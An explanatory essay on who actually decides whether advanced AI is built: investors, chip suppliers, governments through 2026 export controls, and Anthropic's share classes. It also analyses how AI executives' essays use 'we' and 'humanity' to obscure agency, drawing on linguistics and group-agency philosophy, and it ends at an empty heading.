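# Who "we" are when forecasts say humanity will or must build advanced AI

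## Who decides whether advanced AI is built

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often have "we" or "humanity" as their subject, as in "Within a few decades, humanity will build machines that are smarter than people." Most of humanity would take no part in building such machines. Investors would have to pay for the work, manufacturers would have to supply the chips, and the managers of some company would have to order the training of the model. At several points, a government would have to agree, or at least not intervene.

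Each of these steps is a decision point, meaning that an identifiable person or body can approve, refuse or delay it. As of late 2026, for most of the steps, these people and bodies are few enough to name.

### Terms

Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Writers on the subject also use two older, more contested terms.

The term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, dates from 1997. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, it was first used in contrast to "expert systems", programs that applied hand-written rules within one narrow field. Companies such as OpenAI revived it in the 2010s to mean machine intelligence that would rival and then surpass human intelligence, and later relied on it in their marketing. OpenAI's agreement with its investor Microsoft reportedly defines AGI financially, as AI that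 can create $100 billion in profits. So when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in January 2025 that "we know how to build AGI", listeners could have understood him in several ways.

Superintelligence usually means something further off. O'Sullivan, a critic of the idea, describes it in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* as an artificial mind "that surpasses human cognition across all domains" and can improve its own design.

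A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The Center for American Progress names eight in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are also developing frontier models in the United States, as are DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. The list is not meant to be complete, and it can change quickly because a company that doesn't keep improving its models drops off as others advance.

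### The decision points, in order

Investors are the first to decide, because a frontier developer spends heavily before it earns. Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a line-by-line review of the filing by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). An investor who refused Anthropic more money at that point would not have stopped its next model, though refusals some years earlier could have mattered. A public share sale adds an official step, because the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, can delay the date the registration takes effect. But the commission does not approve or disapprove of the shares or the technology.

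AI developers depend on fewer suppliers for chips than for money. Nvidia designs most of the processors on which developers train their models, although Google designs its own. Nvidia is also on the list of frontier developers, and it sells chips to nearly all the others. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced processors, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Any of these companies could refuse a customer, and the governments that license their exports could block a sale. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. The AI Now Institute argues that the industry's reliance on ever more data and computing power has entrenched the handful of companies that already controlled both.

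Developers also need somewhere to house and power the chips. They rent much of their computing from cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and commit to it years ahead. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's filing, while Mowshowitz puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two figures probably count different things. Either one is more than three times the cash Anthropic holds, which suggests that the company will need a great deal of new revenue or investment and that changing its plans would be expensive. Utilities and local planning authorities can also refuse data centres, and public anger at data centres is growing. But a refusal normally stops only that site, and the developer can look for another.

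A model is created in a training run, in which computers adjust its internal numbers over weeks or months until it performs well. Outsiders have less say at this stage than at any other. No US federal agency licenses training. President Trump's *Executive Order 14409*, published in the Federal Register in June 2026, includes a clause, quoted by the Center for American Progress, that its section on frontier models must not be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for development or release. According to the legal journal Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. Some states require companies to file reports and publish safety plans, which is different from requiring permission. In the United States, the executives and boards of about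 half a dozen companies therefore decide whether a training run goes ahead.

Once a model exists, its developer can use it inside the company before selling it, or without ever selling it. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public use over safety concerns (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). The decision to use a model internally is easy to overlook, and it may have the largest consequences. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means having AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A developer could make much progress on that plan with models no customer has seen. The review in the June order comes later, giving the government up to 30 days with a model before release, and only if the company agrees (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order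 drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026).

### Release and the government's say

Release looked like the company's own decision until June 2026. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national from using the models, inside or outside the country, and Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers to be sure of complying. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the government restricted internal use as well as release.

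Anthropic and the Trump administration disagree about the reason for the export controls. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards, and replied that the technique exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. A senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both sides have an interest in defending their own conduct. Anthropic still said that government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in statute.

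At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June as a limited preview. The Next Web (2026) reported roughly 20 approved partners and called it the first time a US company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. Around the same date, the administration let selected companies resume using Anthropic's most advanced model (Ruwitch and Simon 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and in early July OpenAI received clearance to launch GPT-5.6 broadly.

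The Center for American Progress, which opposes the administration on much else, calls the result a de facto licensing system. That seems a fair description of those weeks, but what the system consists of now is less clear. In August the White House finished a "voluntary framework" for testing frontier models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Conner, who also wrote the Center's article and so is not an independent source, worries that officials with unpublished criteria could clear one company's model and hold back a competitor's. At this point, the decision rests with a small group in the executive branch that works to unpublished rules.

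All of these models already existed when officials stepped in, so the government was deciding who could use them and when. That still gives it some influence over what companies build next. The James Madison Institute, in an opinion piece against vetting models before release, observes that an administration that can block a developer's revenue can extract concessions. Anthropic said that applying the standard in the June directive to everyone would essentially stop new releases across the industry. A company that could not expect to sell its next model would have a much harder time paying to train it.

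Governments also decide as customers. The US Department of Defense has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February 2026, after the company tried to negotiate terms for supplying AI for classified systems. The department wants to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic, so the department still had an AI supplier after Anthropic refused its terms.

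In China, the state has wider formal power over release. The James Madison Institute says the government holds a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may say. The piece mentions China only as a warning to Washington, so it is weak evidence of how often the government uses the veto or whether the veto ever extends to training.

### Inside one company

"Anthropic decided" is itself shorthand for a decision by whoever controls the company. A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose who controls it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on 26 October 2026, sets out five classes of stock.

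| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share; at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few matters only | No |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
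| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

Suppose public shareholders propose a motion urging Anthropic to delay its next training run. If four of the seven founders oppose the motion, it fails, because the founders' single share outweighs all Class A shares combined by 50.1 to 49.9. Anthropic tells buyers in the filing that they generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". Lichtenberg (2026) explains an exception in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*: if the founders cannot reach a majority among themselves, their share follows the split in the public's votes. The public would then decide the outcome.

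Control of this kind depends little on ownership. *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns only about 2% of Anthropic. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and could give away 98% and keep the same say over the controlling share. That share lapses only after the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

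In practice, shareholders would rarely vote on a training run. Executives order it, and they answer to the board. The founders' shares don't give them control of the board, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust picks most of the directors. The trust has five seats, four of them filled in October 2026: by Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They could replace directors, and the new directors could replace the chief executive, so the trust has power over any given model, but only indirectly. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust, and he regards it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety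 body.

Of these arrangements, only OpenAI's have been tested in a serious dispute. In November 2023, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, over doubts about his candour. Many employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had no formal control over the board but supplied most of the company's money and computing, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. O'Sullivan attributes his return to Microsoft's leverage and treats the staff as followers. But the staff's threat may have mattered more, since Microsoft's offer would have meant little if nobody had been willing to accept it. On either account, the board had the formal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him from returning.

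### Deciding, contributing and being affected

One rough way to sort people is by what happens to a step in building advanced AI if they refuse. Those who can stop or delay the step by refusing are deciding. Those who supply something necessary that the developer can get elsewhere are contributing. Those whose refusal changes nothing are only affected.

Most AI researchers contribute to advanced AI without deciding whether it is built. A company can usually replace one engineer who declines to work on a model. Several hundred who decline together are much harder to replace, as OpenAI's board found out, so whether people contribute or decide depends partly on whether they can organise. Customers also contribute. They brought Anthropic $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the company keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to study attempts to defeat its safeguards. One cancelled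 subscription would make no noticeable difference. Taxpayers pay for what governments buy, and they have paid for attempts at general AI before. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s, without success according to the AI Now Institute. Buyers of Anthropic's Class A shares also contribute rather than decide, even though they have votes.

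Some actors hold several positions at once. Amazon supplies computing and owns non-voting shares in Anthropic. Yet The Next Web reports that the June export controls followed a conversation in which Amazon's chief executive raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary. This timing does not prove that the chief executive caused the controls, but few of Anthropic's voting shareholders could have had that conversation.

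Other people are affected by these decisions but have little or no say in them. The customers who lost Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June had no part in the directive or in the company's response to it. O'Sullivan points to Boxtown, a working-class and largely Black community in Memphis, where residents live with air pollution from Elon Musk's AI company. They can petition the permitting authorities, which gives them some influence over the site but almost none over the model trained there. Anthropic's charter does mention people in this position. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors decide how to strike that balance, and none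 of the company's five classes of stock gives humanity a vote on it.

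## What "we" refers to in writing about AI

Few people who read that "we are building machines smarter than ourselves" could stop or delay any step of the work. Whether the sentence is true depends on who "we" refers to, and English grammar does little to settle that.

### Inclusive and exclusive "we"

"We're going to the cinema" can be an invitation, or it can tell a listener that she isn't invited. Linguists call "we" inclusive when it includes the listener and exclusive when it doesn't. Many languages have a separate pronoun for each, but English and German use one word for both. *Who's in, who's out?* (Rehbein and Ruppenhofer, 2022) reports that the distinction is nearly universal in Australian languages and common in the Americas.

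Rehbein and Ruppenhofer studied speeches in the German parliament. For each pronoun, they recorded whether it covered the speaker, the people addressed and anyone else. "We must stand together" covers all three, since it refers to the whole country. "We must approve the budget" covers the speaker and the other members of parliament, but nobody else. "As Free Democrats, we..." leaves out most of the people listening. The "we" in "200 years ago, we founded this nation" doesn't cover anyone who is alive today.

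The two researchers did the coding themselves and agreed more than 96% of the time. In an earlier study, they had tried the harder task of identifying which group each "we" referred to, such as the government, the parliament, a party or the country. Agreement on the less common groups was only 59% to 67%. So a careful reader can usually tell whether a "we" includes the audience, but often can't tell which group the speaker means.

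Rehbein and Ruppenhofer argue that speakers exploit this ambiguity. They also suspect, but did not test, that readers resolve it according to their politics. If a German chancellor said "We welcome all refugees", a supporter of the policy might take "we" to mean the country, and an opponent might take it to mean the government. If readers do this, AI enthusiasts and people who fear AI could read the same forecast and disagree about who is building the AI.

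### Six readings in writing about AI

Two essays by chief executives, Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), contain most of the important meanings of "we". Between them, they use "we" or "our" in at least six ways.

| Who "we" are | Example | Author |
|---|---|---|
| The author's company | "we are a superintelligence research company" | Altman |
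| The industry | "We (the whole industry, not just OpenAI) are building a brain for the world" | Altman |
| A research community | "We now know that it's a process where many things can go wrong" | Amodei |
| A nation | "the history of our country" | Amodei |
| Everyone alive | "we still can't easily go to space" | Altman |
| Humanity over time | "when we first learned to control fire" | Amodei |

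"We" sometimes refers to other groups. When Amodei writes of regulation that "we are forcing a wide range of actors to bear economic costs", he must mean legislators, or the citizens and companies that support them, because Anthropic cannot force its competitors to do anything.

An American engineer at OpenAI belongs to every group in the table except the one that learned to control fire, while a shopkeeper in Nairobi belongs to only one of the groups whose members are living. The engineer could move from one "we" to the next without writing anything false about herself, and might not notice. Some of the shifts in executives' essays may happen this way, with no intent to deceive.

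These shifts in meaning can still help the company. The European Review of Books numbered the different "we"s in an essay on superintelligence by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. When Zuckerberg writes that "we must ensure that superintelligence primarily empowers individuals", the reviewer takes "we" to mean Meta, which is setting itself apart from its competitors. But earlier sentences used "we" for everyone, and that meaning carries over. The reviewer thinks that by the end, a reader can no longer separate what Meta is making from what humanity wants.

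### The substitution test

Readers can work out what a "we" refers to by replacing it with each candidate and checking which versions are true. Altman writes that "we have recently built systems that are smarter than people in many ways". This is true if "we" means OpenAI or the AI industry. It is also true of AI researchers, if that means the ones the developers employ, but it is true of Americans only in the sense that some American companies have built such systems. It is false if "we" means everyone alive.

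The claim "Humanity has recently built systems that are smarter than people in many ways" is harder to judge. It seems true in the same way as "humanity reached the Moon in 1969." People often credit the species with what a few of its members did, and the Moon sentence misleads nobody because everyone knows that astronauts made the trip.

This works with some verbs only. Humanity reached the Moon because some humans did, but it would be false to say that humanity decided to go. President Kennedy proposed the landing and the US Congress paid for it. "Build" behaves like "reach", while "choose", "agree" and "accept" behave like "decide". A writer can therefore start from the fair statement that humanity is building advanced AI and slide into the false one that humanity has chosen to build it. (Whether humanity could choose anything at all is a further question.)

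Sentences with "must" or "should" aren't reports, so they need a slightly different check. For these, it is useful to ask whether each candidate for "we" could do what the sentence requires. OpenAI's executives could act on "We must make sure that AI systems are safe", but a ChatGPT subscriber could do almost nothing about it.

Repeating the substitution at every "we" in a paragraph also helps, because a reading that fits one sentence may not fit the next.

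### Sentences without an agent

Many sentences about AI have no "we" to replace. "AI will be built," for example, omits who will build it, which is called agent deletion.

The passive voice is the best-known way to leave out who is acting. Altman predicts that "as datacenter production gets automated", the cost of intelligence will fall towards the cost of electricity. The phrase omits whoever would automate it, presumably the cloud companies and their contractors. Abstract nouns have a similar effect. When Altman writes that "the rate of technological progress will keep accelerating", "progress" replaces the executives who order larger training runs and the investors who pay for them. Amodei describes "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities", although he had explained shortly before that the systems improve "as we add more compute and training tasks", which someone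 has to keep doing.

A writer can also make the technology the subject. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) opens with Masayoshi Son's remark in January 2025 that "AGI is coming very, very soon". Son, who runs the investment company SoftBank, was speaking at President Trump's press conference announcing Stargate, a project to build AI infrastructure. He could have described the same event by saying "My company and its partners will pay for an attempt to build AGI". Listeners could then have wondered whether the attempt would work and who had approved it.

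People who aren't selling AI also talk this way. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study that crowdsourced the public's metaphors for AI, includes one person's comparison of AI to "a runaway train" that "we can't stop". That is close to true if "we" means members of the public acting individually, but it is false of the boards and executives who decide on training runs.

Grammar seems to affect how readers assign responsibility, even when the facts are plain. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an experiment in which some participants read that a Mrs. Smith "toppled the candle" and set fire to a tablecloth, while others read that "the candle toppled". The first wording led people to assign her more blame and more of the cost, although anyone could infer from either version that she had knocked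 the candle over. A later team replicated the result.

The evidence about AI is weaker. Petersen and Almor had 122 students read about a medical chatbot, "Dr. A.I.", whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, the chatbot "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous cure. In the other, it appeared as a tool the company had designed. Petersen and Almor conclude that students held the company less responsible when the chatbot was the grammatical agent. But the effect appears only in a regression that controls for the students' experience with AI. In the raw averages, students held the company slightly more responsible when the chatbot was the agent (72 out of 100) than when it was a tool (69).

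A newer experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), measured people's views, including who should be responsible for harms, before and after they read passages that described AI in more or less human terms. A single reading seems not to have changed opinions much, since the researchers caution that smaller effects may still exist and could matter when people meet such language repeatedly. Neither experiment tested a collective "we" or a sentence such as "AI is coming", so the argument that these forms mislead the public rests mostly on analogy with the candle.

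### Who hands humanity its power

Amodei opens his essay with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence". He then writes, "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted this sentence near the top of its report on 26 January, the day the essay was published.

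"Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" doesn't say who would do the handing, which would be Anthropic, OpenAI and a few other companies. "Handed" also seems wrong, because these companies normally keep their best models on computers they own or rent, and sell access to the models. Customers have hardly been given the power if they can lose that access overnight, as Anthropic's customers did with two models in June 2026.

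"Humanity" therefore also fails the test as the recipient of this power. A more accurate version might read, "A few companies, including mine, are about to acquire almost unimaginable power and sell some of it, under governments that may intervene." Amodei goes on to doubt whether "our social, political, and technological systems possess the maturity" to wield the power. A reader of the revised sentence would more naturally wonder whether these companies are fit to have it, and who could refuse it to them.

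Like the passive, the metaphor of adolescence obscures who is acting, because nobody decides to become an adolescent. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* identified the missing actor between introducing the essay and quoting the sentence about being handed power: "His company will continue to develop AI, by the way."

Elsewhere, the essay does say who is building AI. Amodei writes that AI is already speeding up "our progress in building the next generation of AI systems" at Anthropic, and he lists a "rogue corporate actor" among those who might use powerful AI to seize control. When he proposes remedies, he often names who should act. He says AI companies should disclose how their models misbehave, legislatures should require them to, and wealthy individuals should give more away. The vague sentences are mostly about the technology's arrival,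 including the later claim that stopping it is untenable. This vagueness is odd because few people know more than Amodei about who is building it.

### Altman's parenthesis

Altman's second sentence is "Humanity is close to building digital superintelligence". If he had named his own company, OpenAI, instead of humanity, readers would know to discount the claim as the sort of thing chief executives say about their products. With "humanity" as the subject, the forecast sounds like a report on the whole species, though the evidence for it is the same.

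Near the end, Altman unusually defines "we", as "the whole industry, not just OpenAI". This is a considerable improvement because it excludes the reader from the group building the "brain for the world" and includes OpenAI's rivals in the credit and the responsibility. It still leaves out the investors, suppliers and officials who can refuse to take part.

Altman soon drops this definition. His next sentence predicts that the brain will be easy for everyone to use and that "we will be limited by good ideas". This "we" must be the users, because Altman then says that people who have ideas but can't build them will have their day. In the following paragraph, "we" refers to a research company. The closing wish, "May we scale smoothly", could be about OpenAI or the human race, though "scale" is more often used of companies.

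At least one reader missed the parenthesis. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in Faster, Please!, describes Altman as "painting OpenAI as building 'a brain for the world'". This is an understandable mistake, since Altman runs OpenAI and most of the models and products he mentions are OpenAI's.

Agent deletion matters more in what Altman writes about work. He expects "whole classes of jobs going away". Jobs end when employers stop paying people to do them, so he could have written "employers will stop paying for whole classes of work". His wording makes the losses sound more like something that happens without anyone deciding it, while naming employers brings to mind severance pay, labour law and the possibility that some employers would choose differently.

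He is also vague about who will set the rules, writing that users should have a lot of freedom within "broad bounds society has to decide on". Society has no procedure for deciding these bounds. A legislature or regulator could set them, but until one does, each developer sets them for its own models.

### Guidelines and executives' essays

Vague grammar would matter more in documents meant to tell people what to do. In *Hidden Agents, Explicit Obligations*, Griffin and colleagues (2025) analysed 87 sets of ethics guidelines for AI. They picked out 6,935 statements containing words that express a norm, then applied transitivity analysis, which sorts clauses by what happens, who does it and to whom or what.

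Griffin and colleagues found 11 kinds of agent in the guidelines. The most common were developers, the organisations that deploy AI, and AI systems themselves. Yet the guidelines overwhelmingly left the ethical agency of developers and deployers implied. For example, the invented sentence "Training data should be checked for bias" sets a task but leaves the reader to work out who should do it. The researchers describe an agent as in the background when the text names it elsewhere, so readers can identify it, and as suppressed when readers can't.

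Commentators usually explain the failure of AI ethics guidelines as a gap between principles and practice. Griffin and colleagues think the more basic problem is how the people who write guidelines understand ethical agency. Their figures fit that explanation but don't establish it. Leaving the agent implied does little harm in a document addressed to developers, who know it refers to them. Counting statements also can't show whether companies are more likely to follow guidelines that name them. And ethics guidelines are a different kind of writing from forecasts and strategy papers. *Metadata-Conditioned Moral Grammars* (Lee, 2026) outlines a related study of policy documents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but there are no results so far.

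Even "developers" can be too vague. Griffin interviewed more than 40 senior AI developers for her doctorate. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, she argues that programmers should account for their choices, but that companies or their chief executives should bear legal responsibility. A guideline that says "developers must test for bias" could be addressed to the programmers or to the company.

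In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) worked on a much smaller scale, closely reading two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett found four rhetorical moves in both.

- **Self-exemption.** The author distances himself from grand prophecy and then prophesies. Amodei complains of AI leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to predict cures for most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan.
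- **Teleological naturalization.** The author presents AGI as the next stage of history, so that commercial decisions look like the working out of a long process. Altman has technology carry humanity from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages towards an "Intelligence Age".
- **Qualified acknowledgment.** The author concedes a risk, but the forecast stays as optimistic as before.
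- **Implicit indispensability.** The company seems necessary to a good future without appearing as a business that has competitors and investors.

The collective "we" helps with the last of these, because it "slides between humanity and the firm without marking the transition". In Barkett's best example, which also concerns history, Altman writes that after thousands of years "we have figured out how to melt sand" and turn it into computer chips that can run AI. Here "we" means everyone who ever contributed to science, which hides the companies that design and make the chips. Barkett also criticizes Altman's phrase "deep learning worked" as passive. The phrase is grammatically active, like "the candle toppled", but the complaint is sound because the phrase leaves out the researchers who chose the method and the investors who paid for it.

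Barkett's wider conclusion is less secure. Rival companies have reasons to sound different, so Barkett takes the similarity of the essays as a sign that the companies' position pushes their leaders into this rhetoric. Two essays are weak evidence for this, especially as Amodei used to work at OpenAI, and Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity. The paper also doesn't compare the essays with any by people who don't run AI companies, who may write about the future in much the same way. It analyses the essays' rhetoric but, as Barkett acknowledges, doesn't measure readers' reactions, so it can't show whether the essays persuade anyone.

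Amodei's 2026 essay only partly fits the pattern. He again warns against thinking about AI in a "quasi-religious way", soon after calling the present a "rite of passage". But he now includes his company in the account, discussing the commercial race between AI companies, the trillions of dollars at stake and Anthropic's rising valuation.

### When a collective "we" is fair

Writers have good reasons to say "we". The most obvious is brevity, since a sentence naming every investor, supplier and official behind a training run would be unreadable. Using "we" is harmless if nothing in the argument depends on who they are.

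"We" can also get people to act together. In *When we means you*, Wilson studied a New Zealand rugby team and found leaders using "we" to mean "you", which built solidarity and softened orders and criticism. A captain who says "we need to tackle better" may have two players in mind, and they probably know it. A call to action can even create the group it refers to, as when strangers hear "we should do something" and agree. It would be pedantic to call such a sentence false because the group did not exist yet.

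Sometimes "we" is the more honest word. A researcher who writes "we have built systems that we don't understand" accepts some of the blame, when she could have put it all on her employer. Naming only the chief executives would also excuse the customers and taxpayers who contribute to advanced AI.

The British Psychological Society's *The politics of pronouns* warns that a leader's "we" often implies a consensus or a collective mandate where there may be none. Using "we" can also leave responsibility so widely shared that no one in particular has to do anything. In the rugby team, the players who had to tackle better could tell that they were meant, but few readers of "we must prepare for superintelligence" could say which part of the preparation is theirs.

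A reasonable standard is that a collective "we" misleads when naming the actor would change the reader's conclusion. "We still can't easily go to space" passes, because naming a particular actor wouldn't change what a reader concludes. "Humanity is close to building digital superintelligence" fails for a reader who takes it as a neutral report but would have asked for more evidence if the subject had been OpenAI. It may not fail for an investor who already knows which companies are involved. The standard is awkward to apply because it depends on the audience, but an essay for the general public should meet it for people who don't follow the industry.

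### Critics and safety advocates

Critics of the AI companies also write this way. "Unless we contend with the power vested in these firms," according to the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, "we won't meaningfully be able to hold the industry accountable". The "we" could be voters, Congress, competition regulators or trade unions. Congress can pass a law and a union can strike, so a reader who wants to help needs to know which is meant. "Vested" also leaves out who gave the firms their power.

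O'Sullivan opens his essay against superintelligence talk by writing that "we must seemingly reorganize civilization" around the machines. He is imitating the people he criticises, so this "we" shouldn't count against him. Later, in his own voice, he argues that if people take AGI to be inevitable, "we stop asking whether it should be built" (quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*). This "we" may mean the public, journalists or legislators, and only legislators could do much with the answer. He also doesn't specify there who would build AGI, although he goes on to complain that "a small group of technologists" will determine the future.

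In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp argue that people who call AI humanity's saviour and people who call it an existential threat both neglect the question of who is responsible. Their own "we" clearly refers to the organisation AlgorithmWatch.

Amodei also writes as a safety advocate. He complains that many US policymakers see nothing to worry about, and that some deny AI poses any risk. He then concludes that "Humanity needs to wake up", though the people he has just criticized are policymakers. "US policymakers need to wake up" would have made the demand of people who could meet it, and would have been more confrontational for the head of an AI company to publish.

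The best-known sentence in AI safety does not specify who should act. It comes from a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The open wording probably helped attract hundreds of signatures from people who would have disagreed about who should do what. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed. If the statement had said "AI developers should make it a priority to reduce the risk of extinction", readers could have asked those three what they were going to change.

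## Whether humanity can act, and who may speak for it

People who say that a company or country decided something usually mean it literally. For "humanity must decide whether to build superintelligence" to make literal sense too, humanity would need whatever lets a company or country decide.

### What makes a group an agent

A group agent is a group with procedures that let it form judgments, decide and act as one. The best-known account of such groups is *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. List's *Group Responsibility* (2019) restates their conditions for any kind of agent. An agent represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with what it represents.

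This standard is easy to meet. List accepts that a thermostat meets it, since it registers the room's temperature, has a target and switches the heating on or off to reach that target. A company easily meets it too. Its board can receive a report that a model is dangerous, compare the report with the company's aims and tell the executives to delay.

A group needs more than this to be responsible for what it does. List says it must be able to judge its choices morally and act on that judgment, must have reasonable access to the relevant information, and must control its choices. A company with suitable procedures can meet these conditions, but the pedestrians in a stampede can't because they have no procedures.

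List wants to hold groups responsible because blaming only individuals sometimes assigns less blame than the harm warrants. In 1987 a car ferry, the Herald of Free Enterprise, sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the operating company was extremely careless about safety, yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List thinks the company itself could be blamed. He also suggests that powerful groups in high-stakes work should have to show that they are organised well enough to bear responsibility before they get a licence to operate. So a writer who stops blaming "humanity" for a dangerous AI model can consider whether the company is responsible, as well as a few executives.

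Some philosophers doubt that groups are ever agents. Anthony Quinton thought that "the working class is determined to resist" is an indirect way of saying that most workers are. List replies that economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents, and international relations scholars do the same with states. He argues that if a science can't do without a property, there is at least a provisional reason to think the property is real. An economist could answer that the profit-maximising firm is only a useful simplification. But this dispute matters little to whether humanity is an agent, because it is hard to think of a social science theory that explains events by what humanity believes and wants.

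### Three votes on whether to stop

A majority doesn't give humanity a view without some special procedure. Suppose, for example, that Ana, Ben and Chloe have to decide whether their group should stop developing an AI model.

| | The risk is high | Stop if and only if the risk is high | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

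Each of the three is consistent. Ben thinks the risk is high but worth taking. Chloe would stop if the risk were high, but she thinks it is low. The majority positions, however, contradict one another. One majority holds that the risk is high, and another that the group should stop exactly when the risk is high. Together these imply that the group should stop, but it voted two to one to carry on.

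Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls this the discursive dilemma. He developed it from a paradox that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had found in how panels of judges vote. The group could let all three votes stand, which would respect its members' opinions but make its policy incoherent. It could vote only on the first two questions and deduce the answer to the third, but then it would stop, against the wishes of Ben and Chloe. Or it could keep the decision to carry on and give up one of the other judgments, for example by declaring that the risk is not high, although two of its three members think it is.

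A group can even decide against what every one of its members wants. Pettit imagines three workers who own their company and are considering whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. Each will vote to give up the rise only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three want to keep the rise. But two of the three accept each condition, so if the group votes on each condition and follows the results, it will give up the rise.

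A group could avoid this inconsistency by requiring unanimity, but Pettit points out that it would then fail to decide many pressing questions. Taking the questions one at a time doesn't help either, because a group might agree in January that the risk is high, adopt a rule in March to stop if the risk is high, and vote in June to carry on.

Ana, Ben and Chloe will stop under one procedure and continue under another even if none of them changes their mind, so their opinions alone don't settle what the group has decided. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, uses this point against the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö's proposal that the combined beliefs and desires of any set of people could count as the set's own. If Petersson is right, even a perfect record of what everyone alive thinks about AI wouldn't show what humanity had decided, because humanity has no procedure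 for turning those opinions into a decision.

The United Nations is perhaps the nearest thing to a group agent for humanity. But its members are states, and its General Assembly cannot order a company to halt a training run. States act jointly through treaties, but List distinguishes joint action from group agency. Two people who carry a sofa downstairs, for example, act together without becoming a third agent.

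### What humanity is able to do

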